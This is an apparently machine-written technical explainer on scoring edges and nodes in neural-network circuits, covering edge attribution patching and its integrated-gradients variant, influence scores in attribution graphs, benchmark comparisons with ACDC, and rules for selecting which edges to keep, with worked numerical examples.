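An edge score measures the part of a node's indirect effect that travels along routes beginning with one step, from the node u to a later node v that takes u's output as input. In the IOI task, for example, a head that detects repeated names may have a large node score, but we need edge scores to tell whether it acts on the name mover heads, on an MLP or directly on the logits.

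An analyst can measure the effect of an edge from u to v exactly by patching it. The input of v is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, so the analyst replaces u's term in that sum with its value on the patch input, while every other node still receives u's clean output. The effect of the edge is the resulting change in the metric.

This takes one run per edge, and edges far outnumber nodes. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output). A head reads the residual stream three times, to compute its queries, keys and values, and each reading has its own edge from every earlier node. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports a total of 32,491 edges.

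### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with a linear estimate. Write z_u for the output of u on the clean input and z_u′ for its output on the patch input. Patching the edge from u to v changes the input of v by

z_u′ − z_u

and changes nothing else directly. If we treat the metric as a function of v's input and follow its tangent at the clean run, the effect of the edge is approximately

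edge score = (z_u′ − z_u) · ∇_v m

where ∇_v m is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v. Strictly, the derivation calls for the gradient with respect to u's term alone. Syed and colleagues point out that the two are equal, because v's input is a plain sum and a small change to one term has the same effect as the same change to the total. The three passes of attribution patching supply every gradient and every change in output, so each edge then requires only a dot product.

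Take activations with two coordinates. Suppose a head u outputs (2, 1) on the clean input and (0.5, 2) on the patch input, so its output changes by (−1.5, 1). If the gradient of the logit difference at the input of a later head v is (0.8, 0.2), the edge from u to v scores

−1.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −1.0

Patching this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1, so the edge helps the model. If an MLP also reads u's output and the gradient at the MLP's input is (−0.2, 0.5), the edge from u to the MLP scores −1.5 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.5 = +0.8, so that edge hurts the model.

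If u has no other outgoing edges, its node score under attribution patching is −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2. In general, a node's score is the sum of its outgoing edges' EAP scores, because the gradient at the node's output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds into. A node with a score near zero can therefore have two strong edges whose scores cancel.

Sign conventions vary for edges too. Syed and colleagues plot the change in the logit difference, so helpful edges are negative. On IOI, edges from the name mover heads average −0.09 and edges from the "negative" heads average +0.31. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* first multiplies the metric by −1 to turn it into a loss, so helpful edges are positive. Some papers report node and edge scores side by side, such as *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which calls the node scores node attribution patching (NAP) and the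 edge scores EAP.

### Interpolating between inputs

EAP shares the saturation problem of attribution patching: if the gradient at v's input is zero on the clean run, every edge into v scores zero. EAP-IG, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced, borrows the remedy of integrated gradients and averages the gradient over N points:

edge score = (z_u′ − z_u) · (1/N) · Σ ∇_v m(x′ + (k/N)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, N

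Here x and x′ are the token embeddings of the clean and patch inputs, and only these embeddings are interpolated. For "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", the analyst sets the second token's embedding to a point part of the way from "key" to "keys", runs the rest of the model as usual, and records the gradient at every node's input.

Suppose the gradient at v's input in the earlier example is (0, 0) on the clean input, so EAP scores the edge from u to v as 0. Suppose also that N = 5, and that the gradient is (0.8, 0.2) at the three points nearest the patch input and zero at the other two. The average gradient is (0.48, 0.12), and the score becomes −1.5 × 0.48 + 1 × 0.12 = −0.6.

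Marks and colleagues' integrated gradients interpolate each node's activation rather than the inputs, so they have to work through the model stage by stage. Interpolating the inputs changes all activations at once, so five forward and backward passes are enough to score every edge, however deep the model is. Interpolating the inputs also gives a non-zero gradient for KL divergence, a metric EAP can't use.

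The method that uses less compute doesn't guarantee that the score converges on the exact effect of the edge. As the input moves from x′ to x, the output of u may not move in a straight line from z_u′ to z_u, and the outputs of all the other nodes change too. The average gradient times the change in u is therefore no longer the integral that equals u's patching effect. Using more steps makes the average more precise but doesn't correct for this difference.

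In practice this seems to matter little for finding circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested several variants on six tasks in GPT-2 small, and the slower method of Marks and colleagues did about as well as EAP-IG. So did a simple alternative that averages two gradients, one on the clean input and one on the patch input, except on subject-verb agreement, where EAP-IG did better. The two-gradient method never runs the model on blended embeddings, which Syed and colleagues suspect are anomalous inputs. They offer this as the reason EAP misjudges some edges from the embeddings.

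Implementations also differ in the points where they take the gradient. With one step, the formula above takes it only at the clean input, so EAP-IG is identical to EAP. Arora and colleagues note that in the MIB benchmark's code, one-step EAP-IG takes the gradient at a different point, so the two methods are not identical there.

### Edges between features

Edges in a sparse feature circuit need a different formula, because an SAE computes many features from the same activation. The gradient at an MLP's input reflects every effect the MLP has, but the score for an edge into a single feature d should count only the effect that passes through d.

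Marks and colleagues draw edges only between neighbouring parts of the model. Some run from the residual stream to the attention or MLP features that read it, or from those features to the residual stream after them. For these edges the score is a product of two gradients and a change:

edge score = ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean)

From right to left, the factors in this product are how far u moves, how much d moves per unit of u, and how much the metric moves per unit of d. For "The teacher", their metric is log P("are") − log P("is"). If a feature for singular nouns falls by 2.5 from the clean input to the patch input, each unit of it raises a later feature by 0.4, and each unit of the later feature lowers the metric by 0.5, then the edge between the two features scores −0.5 × 0.4 × (−2.5) = +0.5.

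Other edges run from a residual stream feature at one layer to a residual stream feature at the next. Here the plain product counts too much. Backpropagation from d to u returns the total gradient, which includes the routes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, and the circuit already has edges for those routes. Marks and colleagues therefore subtract them:

edge score = ∇_d m · (∇_u d − Σ ∇_i d · ∇_u i) · (u_patch − u_clean), summed over the intermediate nodes i

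Suppose three nodes have values u, i = 2u and d = u + i, and the metric equals d. If patching lowers u by 1, then i falls by 2 and d falls by 3, so the true effect of u is −3. The total gradient of d with respect to u is 3, of which 2 comes through i.

| Edge | Plain product | With the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| u → i | 1 × 2 × (−1) = −2 | −2 |
| i → d | 1 × 1 × (−2) = −2 | −2 |
| u → d | 1 × 3 × (−1) = −3 | 1 × (3 − 1 × 2) × (−1) = −1 |

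With plain products, the scores of the two edges that leave u add up to −5, although u's total effect is −3. After the subtraction they add up to −3, because the direct edge's score includes only the effect that bypasses i. The edge from i to d still repeats the −2 from the edge from u to i, because it is the next step on the same route. Adding up all the edge scores in a diagram therefore doesn't give a total effect, even after the subtraction. Adding up EAP scores doesn't either, because the score of an edge into v includes all of v's downstream effects.

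The subtraction relies on the attention and MLP in each layer running in parallel, as they do in the Pythia models, so that neither takes the other's output as input. In GPT-2, the MLP takes the attention output of its own layer as input. With ordinary backpropagated gradients, a route from u through the attention and then the MLP to d would appear in both the attention term and the MLP term, so the formula would subtract it twice and would need a correction for such models.

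An error node is a vector, with 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M, so computing all of ∇_u d for an edge into one would take a backward pass per coordinate. Marks and colleagues avoid this by computing ∇_d m, holding it constant, and taking its dot product with d. The result is a single number, and one more backward pass gives its gradient with respect to u, which is the required product of ∇_d m and ∇_u d.

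Attribution graphs avoid most of these approximations, because the replacement model makes the direct effects between features linear on the given prompt.

### Recovering circuits that people found by hand

Before EAP, the standard automatic method was ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. ACDC works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time. If patching an edge changes the metric by less than a threshold, ACDC removes that edge and continues with the remaining graph.

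ACDC can handle some redundancy that independent scores miss, because the edges it removes stay removed. If either of two edges is enough for the right answer, both score zero when patched alone. ACDC removes the first edge it tests, but keeps the second because removing both would destroy the behaviour. The order of the tests therefore determines which edge it keeps.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. Two of the tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, used GPT-2 small, and the third, completing Python docstrings, used a small attention-only model. In Greater-Than, for example, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and has to continue with a number above 41. They treated the hand-found circuits as correct, varied the number of edges each method kept, and recorded the share of the circuit's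 edges it found and the share of other edges it kept by mistake. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is the probability that a random edge in the circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

EAP had the highest AUC on IOI and Greater-Than, while ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on docstrings. EAP's success is surprising because it only estimates the effects that ACDC measures, and estimates them badly. When Syed and colleagues patched every edge exactly on the docstring task, EAP scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in the exact scores. The slope was 0.53, meaning that true effects were typically about half as large as the estimates. In a diagram shaded by EAP scores, an edge drawn twice as dark as another could easily have the smaller effect.

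But AUC depends only on how the edges are ranked, so rough estimates of their scores can be enough. On IOI, the scores of edges in the hand-found circuit had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.008 for the other edges. Only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. This did better than EAP alone on the docstring task.

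This evidence is limited because it judges methods against circuits found by hand, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. The IOI circuit, for example, omits the first MLP because Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) patched each node of GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI prompts and counted how often the output changed. Some nodes outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it, and patching the first MLP changed the output 99.9 percent of the time. A method that correctly ranks edges into this MLP highly would therefore score worse against the reference circuit.

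### Overlap and faithfulness

High overlap can also be misleading, because a circuit can include nearly all the right nodes and still not work. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90 percent of the hand-found nodes had a faithfulness of 0. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51 percent. Faithfulness here is the same ratio as for feature circuits, except that the paper patches the edges outside the circuit instead of setting nodes to their averages.

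The paper's main experiment scored every edge of GPT-2 small on six tasks with EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching, then built circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges from each set of scores.

| Task | EAP-IG compared with EAP | Exact patching compared with both |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | similar; both level off near 0.6 | clearly better, above 0.8 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | similar; both eventually pass 0.8 | better up to about 500 edges |
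| Greater-Than | about 0.1 higher for small circuits | no clear lead |
| Country of a capital city | at least 0.2 higher at every size | no clear lead |
| Subject-verb agreement | much higher | also avoids EAP's failure |
| Category of an object | much higher, and the gap grows | below the best EAP-IG circuit |

On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. One cause was that they lacked the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which this task depends on and the other methods scored highly. EAP also selected many heads that had no incoming edges in the circuit. The paper removes such heads because they receive only patched input, and at 100 and 200 edges this left EAP with no circuit. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit was far less faithful than EAP-IG's, yet it overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit. Overlap counts every edge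 equally, so losing one edge barely lowers it, even if that edge carries the whole input.

Overlap between the circuits of two tasks has similar limits. The circuits for naming an object's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and for naming a capital's country share 58 percent of their combined nodes. The category circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. A symmetric measure of overlap gives the same value in both directions, so it can't predict both results.

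EAP-IG is more accurate than EAP mainly among the top 50 or so edges, which is where accuracy counts, since most of the 32,491 edges hardly matter. Its scores correlate more strongly with the exact scores than EAP's do (above 0.8 on every task), but EAP's ranking of all the edges is closer to the exact one. In the same comparison on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 examples per task, EAP-IG was ahead wherever the two methods differed noticeably.

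Higher faithfulness doesn't always mean better edge scores. On the category task, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges, and neither exact-patching circuit matched it. The paper suggests the EAP-IG circuit may do so well because it leaves out heads that reduce the model's performance. Those heads contribute to the model's behavior, so a diagram without them would make the mechanism look simpler than it is.

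### Models with known circuits

A third way to judge a method is to test it on models whose circuits are known. Gupta and colleagues started from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Compiled models have known circuits but unnatural weights, most of which are zero, so they trained new transformers to match them. During training they swapped activations in both the compiled and the new model and penalised differences between the two outputs. They also penalised any change in the output when they patched a component outside the circuit. They compared methods on 16 such models using the AUC over edges. The models' tasks include counting how often "x" has appeared so far and spotting spam by keywords.

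| Comparison | p-value | Probability that the first has the higher AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC and EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| ACDC and EAP-IG | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG and EAP | 0.0006 | 0.89 |

ACDC is far better than plain EAP here, which reverses the result of Syed and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues conclude from the second row that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but the test can't show that. With 16 models, a p-value of 0.10 means only that they couldn't detect a difference, although the effect size of 0.56 does suggest that any difference is modest. They also credit the integrated gradients version to Marks and colleagues and used 10 steps, so it may not be the input-blending method of *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

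The benchmark probably puts EAP at a particular disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to near perfection. The choice of metric may have made this worse. For classification tasks, they ran ACDC with KL divergence but EAP with cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the right answer. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain, so EAP gets little signal from a nearly perfect model. A logit difference doesn't flatten out like this, so using it might have narrowed the gap. The models are also tiny and perform one algorithm each, while GPT-2's heads and MLPs serve many purposes. For a language model, the result gives good reason to distrust plain EAP where the model is very confident, but it doesn't establish that ACDC would find the better circuit.

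In MIB, Mueller and colleagues use a different measure, which needs neither a reference circuit nor a choice of circuit size. They measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them, and plot it against size. The area under the curve is larger for methods that find performance-improving parts early. The area between the curve and 1 is smallest for methods whose circuits behave like the full model, including its mistakes. Across four tasks and five models, attribution methods and methods that train an on-off mask over the model's parts did best. Arora and colleagues later added RelP's altered backward pass to MIB's EAP and EAP-IG and report that it works well for edges between heads and MLPs.

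The methods still disagree about individual components. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its scores by training, finds that the disagreement on MIB comes mainly from the MLPs. This fits the earlier finding that attribution patching can estimate MLP outputs very badly. In a diagram of heads and MLPs, the shading of an MLP and its edges is therefore the first thing to confirm with exact patching.

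## Scoring total influence in an attribution graph

An edge in an attribution graph gives only the amount that one node adds directly to the input of another on a single prompt, whereas an EAP score estimates how patching a connection would change the output. The edge's value is exact within the replacement model. Most features affect the output through other features, so an analyst has to combine edges to get one score per node, and this step introduces approximation.

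### Why direct effects are linear

The replacement model handles a transformer's three main sources of nonlinearity in two ways. It replaces the MLPs, including their activation functions, with transcoder features, and it fixes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values on the prompt.

A feature's pre-activation is the dot product of the residual stream with a fixed encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues set pre-activations below a threshold to 0 and leave those above it unchanged, which gives the feature's activation. An active feature adds its activation times a fixed decoder vector to the MLP outputs. One feature's output therefore reaches the next feature through the residual stream and the attention heads, without going through an MLP's activation function.

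An attention head's output at position t is

Σ (attention from t to s) · M · x_s, summed over the positions s up to t

where x_s is the vector that the head reads at position s and M is a fixed matrix. In the original model the attention weights depend on these vectors, so doubling x_s can much more than double the output or hardly change it. With the weights frozen, doubling x_s exactly doubles what it contributes. Freezing the normalisation divisor likewise turns that step into multiplication by a constant.

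The features' thresholds are the only remaining nonlinearity. If feature A adds 2 to feature B's pre-activation, doubling A's activation makes it add 4, but B stays inactive unless its total input passes the threshold. So direct effects on pre-activations are linear, but effects that pass through several features may not be. Freezing attention also excludes any effect a feature has by changing where the heads attend.

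### The edge weight

The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge weight = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st is the change in the pre-activation of t for each unit of a_s. Ameisen and colleagues call w_st a virtual weight, because no single parameter of the model corresponds to it. It adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, through any number of attention heads but through no other feature. A route through another feature counts as two edges.

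Suppose a source feature has an activation of 10 on the token "Digital" and a target feature is at the last token of the prompt. They are at different positions, so only attention heads can connect them. One head gives "Digital" an attention weight of 0.6, and the source's decoder vector, multiplied by that head's matrix, has a dot product of 0.5 with the target's encoder vector. For another head, these numbers are 0.1 and −1. If we ignore normalisation, the virtual weight is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.2, and the edge weight is 10 × 0.2 = 2.

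A cross-layer feature's edge to a target sums the effects of all the feature's decoder vectors that write to the residual stream before the target reads from it. Token and error nodes have no activation, so the vector they add to the residual stream replaces the product of activation and decoder vector. For an edge into an output node, the logit replaces the pre-activation.

Because everything between the nodes is linear, a target's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges:

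h_t = Σ a_s · w_st, summed over all earlier nodes s

plus a constant if the transcoder has bias terms. (The formula that Ameisen and colleagues print leaves out a_s, but their text describes the sum of the edges, which includes it.) A feature with incoming edges of −1 and +3 thus has a pre-activation of 2, and the graph accounts for all of it. The edges of a sparse feature circuit don't add up in this way. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the weights as exact direct effects, conditional on the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors. They are exact for the replacement model on one prompt and don't predict what a large change to a feature would do.

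### From edges to influence

Each edge is in the units of its target. An edge of +3 into a feature with a pre-activation of 4 supplies most of that feature's input, while an edge of +3 into a feature with a pre-activation of 100 supplies very little. An analyst therefore can't compare edges with different targets, or chain them together, before putting them on a common scale. Ameisen and colleagues calculate influence in four steps:

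1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply the resulting shares along each path from a node to an output, and add up the products for all the paths.
4. If the graph has several outputs, average the results, weighting each output by its probability.

Consider a graph with one output L, two features f1 and f2, two input tokens e1 and e2, and one error node.

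| Target | Incoming edges | Sum of absolute values | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | +3 from f1, −1 from f2 | 4 | f1 0.75, f2 0.25 |
| f1 | +2 from e1, +2 from the error node | 4 | e1 0.5, error 0.5 |
| f2 | −1 from e1, +3 from e2 | 4 | e1 0.25, e2 0.75 |

The features f1 and f2 connect directly to L, so their influences are their shares, 0.75 and 0.25. The token e1 has two paths to L, one through f1 with strength 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and one through f2 with strength 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so its influence is their sum, 0.4375. The error node has only the path through f1, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The token e2 has only the path through f2, so its influence is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

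A real graph has far too many paths to list, but matrix algebra gives the same result. Let A be the matrix of shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A holds the paths of one edge. Squaring it gives the paths of two edges, because matrix multiplication multiplies the shares along each route and adds up the routes. The total over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

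where I is the identity matrix. The series ends, because edges only run forward through the model and no path can be longer than the longest chain of nodes. In the example it ends at A². The row of B for L contains the five influences.

Now suppose L has a probability of 0.8 and the graph also includes an output token M, which has a probability of 0.2 and gets all its input from f2. The influence of f1 falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and that of f2 rises to 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4.

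When B has targets in rows, the output weights have to multiply it from the left. The pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues puts them on the right, so code that follows it would measure the influence of the outputs on the other nodes and give every node a score of zero.

### Why the influences add up to more than 1

The five influences in the example add up to 2 because every path to L starts at a token or the error node and passes through a feature, and the path's strength counts towards both nodes' scores. The three starting nodes add up to 1 (0.4375 + 0.375 + 0.1875), and so do the two features. Influence scores are therefore not shares of a fixed total. A feature can score 0.75 and a token 0.4375, even though these add up to more than 1, since much of the token's influence passes through the feature.

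You can also picture the calculation as a random walk that starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its share. A node's influence is the probability that the walk visits it, and the sum of all influences is the average number of steps before the walk reaches a token or an error node.

This number depends on the transcoder as well as the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length from the tokens to the output of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features, each amplifying the one before. The cross-layer graph replaces these features with features in the first layer. Every feature in such a chain can have a high influence, so a graph with many strong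 nodes may just repeat the same information. But the cross-layer graph may also hide something real, because it doesn't show the Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another in turn in the per-layer graph.

### Influence and the effect of removing a node

Influence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a node raises or lowers a logit. In the example, f2 lowers the logit of L, but its influence is 0.25, just as it could be for a feature that raises it. The signed edge from f2 to L shows the direction, but for a node several steps away, a reader would have to follow every path to work out whether the net effect is positive or negative.

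Two other scores for the same graph show what else is lost. We assume zero thresholds and no bias terms, so L starts at 3 − 1 = 2. The signed contribution keeps the signs and divides each edge by the target's actual pre-activation. The last column shows the effect of removing a node and recalculating the graph, including the thresholds.

| Node | Influence | Signed contribution to L | Change in L when removed |
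|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.75 | +3 | −3 |
| e1 | 0.4375 | +2 | −2 |
| Error node | 0.375 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| f2 | 0.25 | −1 | +1 |
| e2 | 0.1875 | −1.5 | +1 |

The contributions of token e2 and the error node to L are equal in size and opposite in sign, but e2 has half the error node's influence because the inputs to f2 partly cancel. Token e2 adds 3 to f2's pre-activation and e1 subtracts 1, which leaves 2, but the influence calculation divides by the sum of their absolute values, 4. Removing e2 would also have a smaller effect than its signed contribution suggests, because f2's pre-activation would fall to −1 but its activation would only fall to 0.

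In this graph, ranking nodes by influence gives much the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing them. But influence can be a very poor guide to the effect of removal when a node has two strong routes with opposite effects. A token that adds 5 to a logit through one feature and subtracts 5 through another may have a very high influence, although removing it would leave the logit unchanged. Its signed total would be zero, which would hide both routes. So influence is better for deciding which parts of a mechanism to look at, while a signed total is better for estimating a node's net effect.

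For its graphs of MLP neurons, *ADAG* (2026) adds up the signed effects along all paths by running a backward pass from the sum of the most likely output logits through a locally linear version of the model.

Ameisen and colleagues also mention an alternative first step, setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. In the example, f1 would then supply all of L's input and have an influence of 1. The token e1 and the error node would get 0.5 each, while f2 and e2 would drop to zero. This version of influence measures only support for the output, so an analyst using it couldn't see the inhibition.

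### Completeness and replacement scores

An analyst also needs to know how much of the graph the unlabelled error nodes account for. Ameisen and colleagues use two summary scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) also uses them.

The replacement score is the share of the total path strength that runs from input tokens to the output entirely through features. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so no path from a token can pass through one, and the rest of the total comes from paths that begin at error nodes. In a complete graph, the replacement score is therefore the summed influence of the tokens, which in the example is 0.4375 + 0.1875 = 0.625.

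The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node, the analyst calculates the share of its input that comes from features or tokens and not from error nodes, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence. In the example the shares are 1 for L, 0.5 for f1 and 1 for f2. If L has a weight of 1, the completeness score is

(1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) / (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) = 0.8125

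Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. A path that starts at an error node and then passes through a well-explained feature adds nothing to the replacement score, but the feature's link to the output still counts towards completeness.

The gap between the completeness and replacement scores tends to grow with path length. If each node got 80 percent of its input from features and tokens, a path with two steps would avoid error nodes 64 percent of the time, and a path with four steps 41 percent. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for the per-layer ones, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Nodes in the per-layer graph get almost as much of their input from features and tokens, but the paths have more steps at which an error can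 enter.

Neither score detects a difference in mechanism. A transcoder that reproduced the model's MLP outputs perfectly by a different mechanism would score 1 on both. Better reconstruction also doesn't always give higher scores. Der and colleagues compared three kinds of SAE on 300 conversations and got the highest scores from one trained to reconstruct both single tokens and the average over a whole turn, even though it reconstructed single tokens slightly worse than an ordinary SAE. Both scores also rose as conversations got longer, so scores from prompts of very different lengths are hard to compare. Der and colleagues don't establish why the scores rose, but they suggest that token embeddings may supply a smaller part of the influence in long contexts.

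### Comparison with ablations

Influence is a property of the graph, so experiments are needed to show whether it reflects the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in turn and measuring the change in the model's output distribution with KL divergence. They then correlated the logarithm of this effect with the logarithm of each of three scores. Influence predicted the effect best, followed by the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output and then the feature's activation. This supports the main reason for calculating influence, which is that many features affect the output through other features, and the weight of a direct edge doesn't include those indirect effects.

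For pairs of features, they also calculated the earlier feature's influence on the later one, ablated the earlier feature, and recorded the relative change in the later one's activation. The Spearman correlation between influence and this change, which compares only the order of the values, averaged 0.72. In the three graphs they plot, few pairs have a high influence and no ablation effect, or a low influence and a large effect.

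A rank correlation of 0.72 leaves about half of the variation in the ranks unexplained (0.72² ≈ 0.52). With this correlation, a feature near the top of the list is probably more important than one near the bottom, but the order of two features with similar scores is much less reliable. The correlation also doesn't show that a feature with twice the influence has twice the effect. The comparison with the output used logarithms, which clearly separate large effects from tiny ones but show little difference between 0.2 and 0.3. Both tests also ignored signs.

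The ablations also favoured the graph more than ordinary ones would. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed, so the tests can't reveal a feature's effects through attention. For the pairs of features, they held the MLP outputs at precomputed values from the ablated feature's layer to two layers later. They acknowledge that, with attention frozen, such an experiment is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, since it applies the same decoder and encoder vectors through the same fixed weights. Some of the 0.72 probably comes from such pairs, and the harder test is whether predictions hold over several steps.

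Some of the disagreement may come from features the graph omits because they are inactive on the prompt. When an ablation removes the inhibition that kept such a feature off, the feature can switch on and compensate. Cancelling routes and thresholds like those in the worked example would also lower the correlation. The reported results don't separate these causes.

### The calculation in circuit-tracer

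By default, Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library selects the ten most likely next tokens as outputs, or fewer if fewer make up 95 percent of the probability. It then runs one backward pass for each target node, starting from the point where the target reads the residual stream. It blocks the gradient at the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and the earlier MLP outputs, so the pass returns the direct effects of all earlier nodes on that target. These fill one row of the matrix of edge weights. The library calculates influence scores from the finished matrix and uses the scores to prune the graph for display.

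Longer prompts have more active features and so need more backward passes. The package documentation by Hanna and colleagues gives a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues have roughly a hundred active features per token, so a prompt of about 75 tokens would reach that limit. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues build the graph outwards from the output, repeatedly expanding the nodes with the highest estimated influence. They count unexpanded nodes as errors, so some of the "error" in a partly built graph may come from features that the analyst hasn't traced yet.

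Users can also replace the default outputs with another function of the logits, such as the difference between two tokens' logits. This restores some of the control that an attribution graph lacks because it has no patch input. As in activation patching, the logit difference cancels the direct effect of any feature that raises both logits equally.

### Uses in 2026

Hanna and Ameisen used influence to study whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the word after that will be "accountant". In graphs for five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they looked for planning features, which are features at the last token that represent the later word, here "accountant". They then measured the proportion of the total influence between the inputs and the output that passed through these features.

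More influence passed through the planning features when a model correctly chose "an" than when it failed to. For "a", the more common article, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The share of influence passing through the planning features was never large, which Hanna and Ameisen attribute to features that promote both articles. These features strongly support "an" without helping the model choose it over "a".

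The ablations show that a low proportion would have been misleading here. Setting the planning features to zero made models less likely to produce "an" where they had succeeded. Multiplying the features by 5 greatly improved performance where models had failed, but doing the same to random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect on examples with "a". A small share of the influence was therefore enough to decide between the two articles. Using the difference between the logits of "an" and "a" as the output might have made this visible in the graph itself.

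Hanna and Ameisen also boosted the planning features while freezing all the others, which left only the planning features' direct effect on the output. This hurt performance as often as it helped. Much of the planning features' effect seems to come from activating later features that promote "a" or "an", and a score based only on direct edges to the output would leave out this indirect effect.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to graphs whose nodes cover more than one position. It traces features in an image-generating diffusion model, where a typical graph for an image-side feature has about 10,000 nodes. It merges the copies of a feature at different positions by summing their attributions, then ranks the merged nodes by influence. If the attributions keep their signs, opposite effects at different positions cancel before the influence calculation, as they also do in a sum of indirect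 effects over positions.

Der and colleagues instead used one node for each feature in each turn of a conversation, and tested the edges by intervention. In each graph, they took the 40 strongest edges between layers. For each edge, they added a small vector in the source feature's direction throughout its turn and measured the change in the target's pre-activation. The signs of these changes matched those of the edge weights almost perfectly over 36,000 interventions. The sizes agreed less well, and the agreement weakened as conversations grew from two turns to six. They attribute this to higher-order effects, which their first-order edge weights leave out and which build up over longer sequences.

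## Selecting the nodes and edges to keep

Once every node or edge has a score, the analyst needs a rule for which ones to keep. Two analysts with identical scores can end up with different circuits, because selection rules differ in how they handle negative scores and where they set the cutoff.

### Four rules applied to one list

Take seven edges with the following scores, where a positive score means that the edge helps the model give the right answer:

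A +2.0, B −1.5, C +0.9, D −0.6, E +0.5, F +0.3, G −0.2

Four rules are common:

- **Fixed threshold:** keep every edge whose absolute score reaches a set value, here 0.5.
- **Top k by absolute score:** ignore the signs, sort the edges by size and keep the first k, here 3.
- **Top k by signed score:** sort from the most positive to the most negative and keep the first k, again 3.
- **Cumulative share:** sort by absolute score and add edges until they account for a set share of the total, here 80 percent of 6.0.

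To see how the choice affects faithfulness, suppose the effects simply add up and the metric is 0 with no edges. The full model's metric is then 1.4, the sum of all seven scores.

| Rule | Edges kept | Metric of the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | A, B, C, D, E | 1.3 | 0.93 |
| Top 3 by absolute score | A, B, C | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 by signed score | A, C, E | 3.4 | 2.43 |
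| 80 percent cumulative share | A, B, C, D | 0.8 | 0.57 |

The signed rule leaves out B, the second-strongest edge in the model, and its circuit performs more than twice as well as the full model. Adding an edge can also make a circuit less faithful. Adding D to A, B and C lowers faithfulness from 1.00 to 0.57, because D hurts performance and the circuit still lacks the edges that offset it.

A fixed threshold lets the circuit grow or shrink with the number of strong edges, but it has to suit the scale of the scores. Top k makes circuits equal in size, which helps when comparing methods, but the choice of k may exclude strong edges or include useless ones. A cumulative share works on any scale, but a long tail of tiny scores can distort it. If ten edges score 1 and another 30,000 score 0.001, the small scores make up 30 of the total 40, and an 80 percent rule would keep 22,000 of the weak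 edges.

### Keeping the circuit connected

None of these rules checks that the edges form a route from the input to the output. Consider an input I, two intermediate nodes P and Q, and an output O, with these edge scores:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| I → P | 0.9 |
| I → Q | 0.5 |
| Q → O | 0.4 |
| P → O | 0.2 |

If we keep only two edges, top-k selection picks I → P and I → Q. Neither edge reaches the output, so the circuit can't affect the output.

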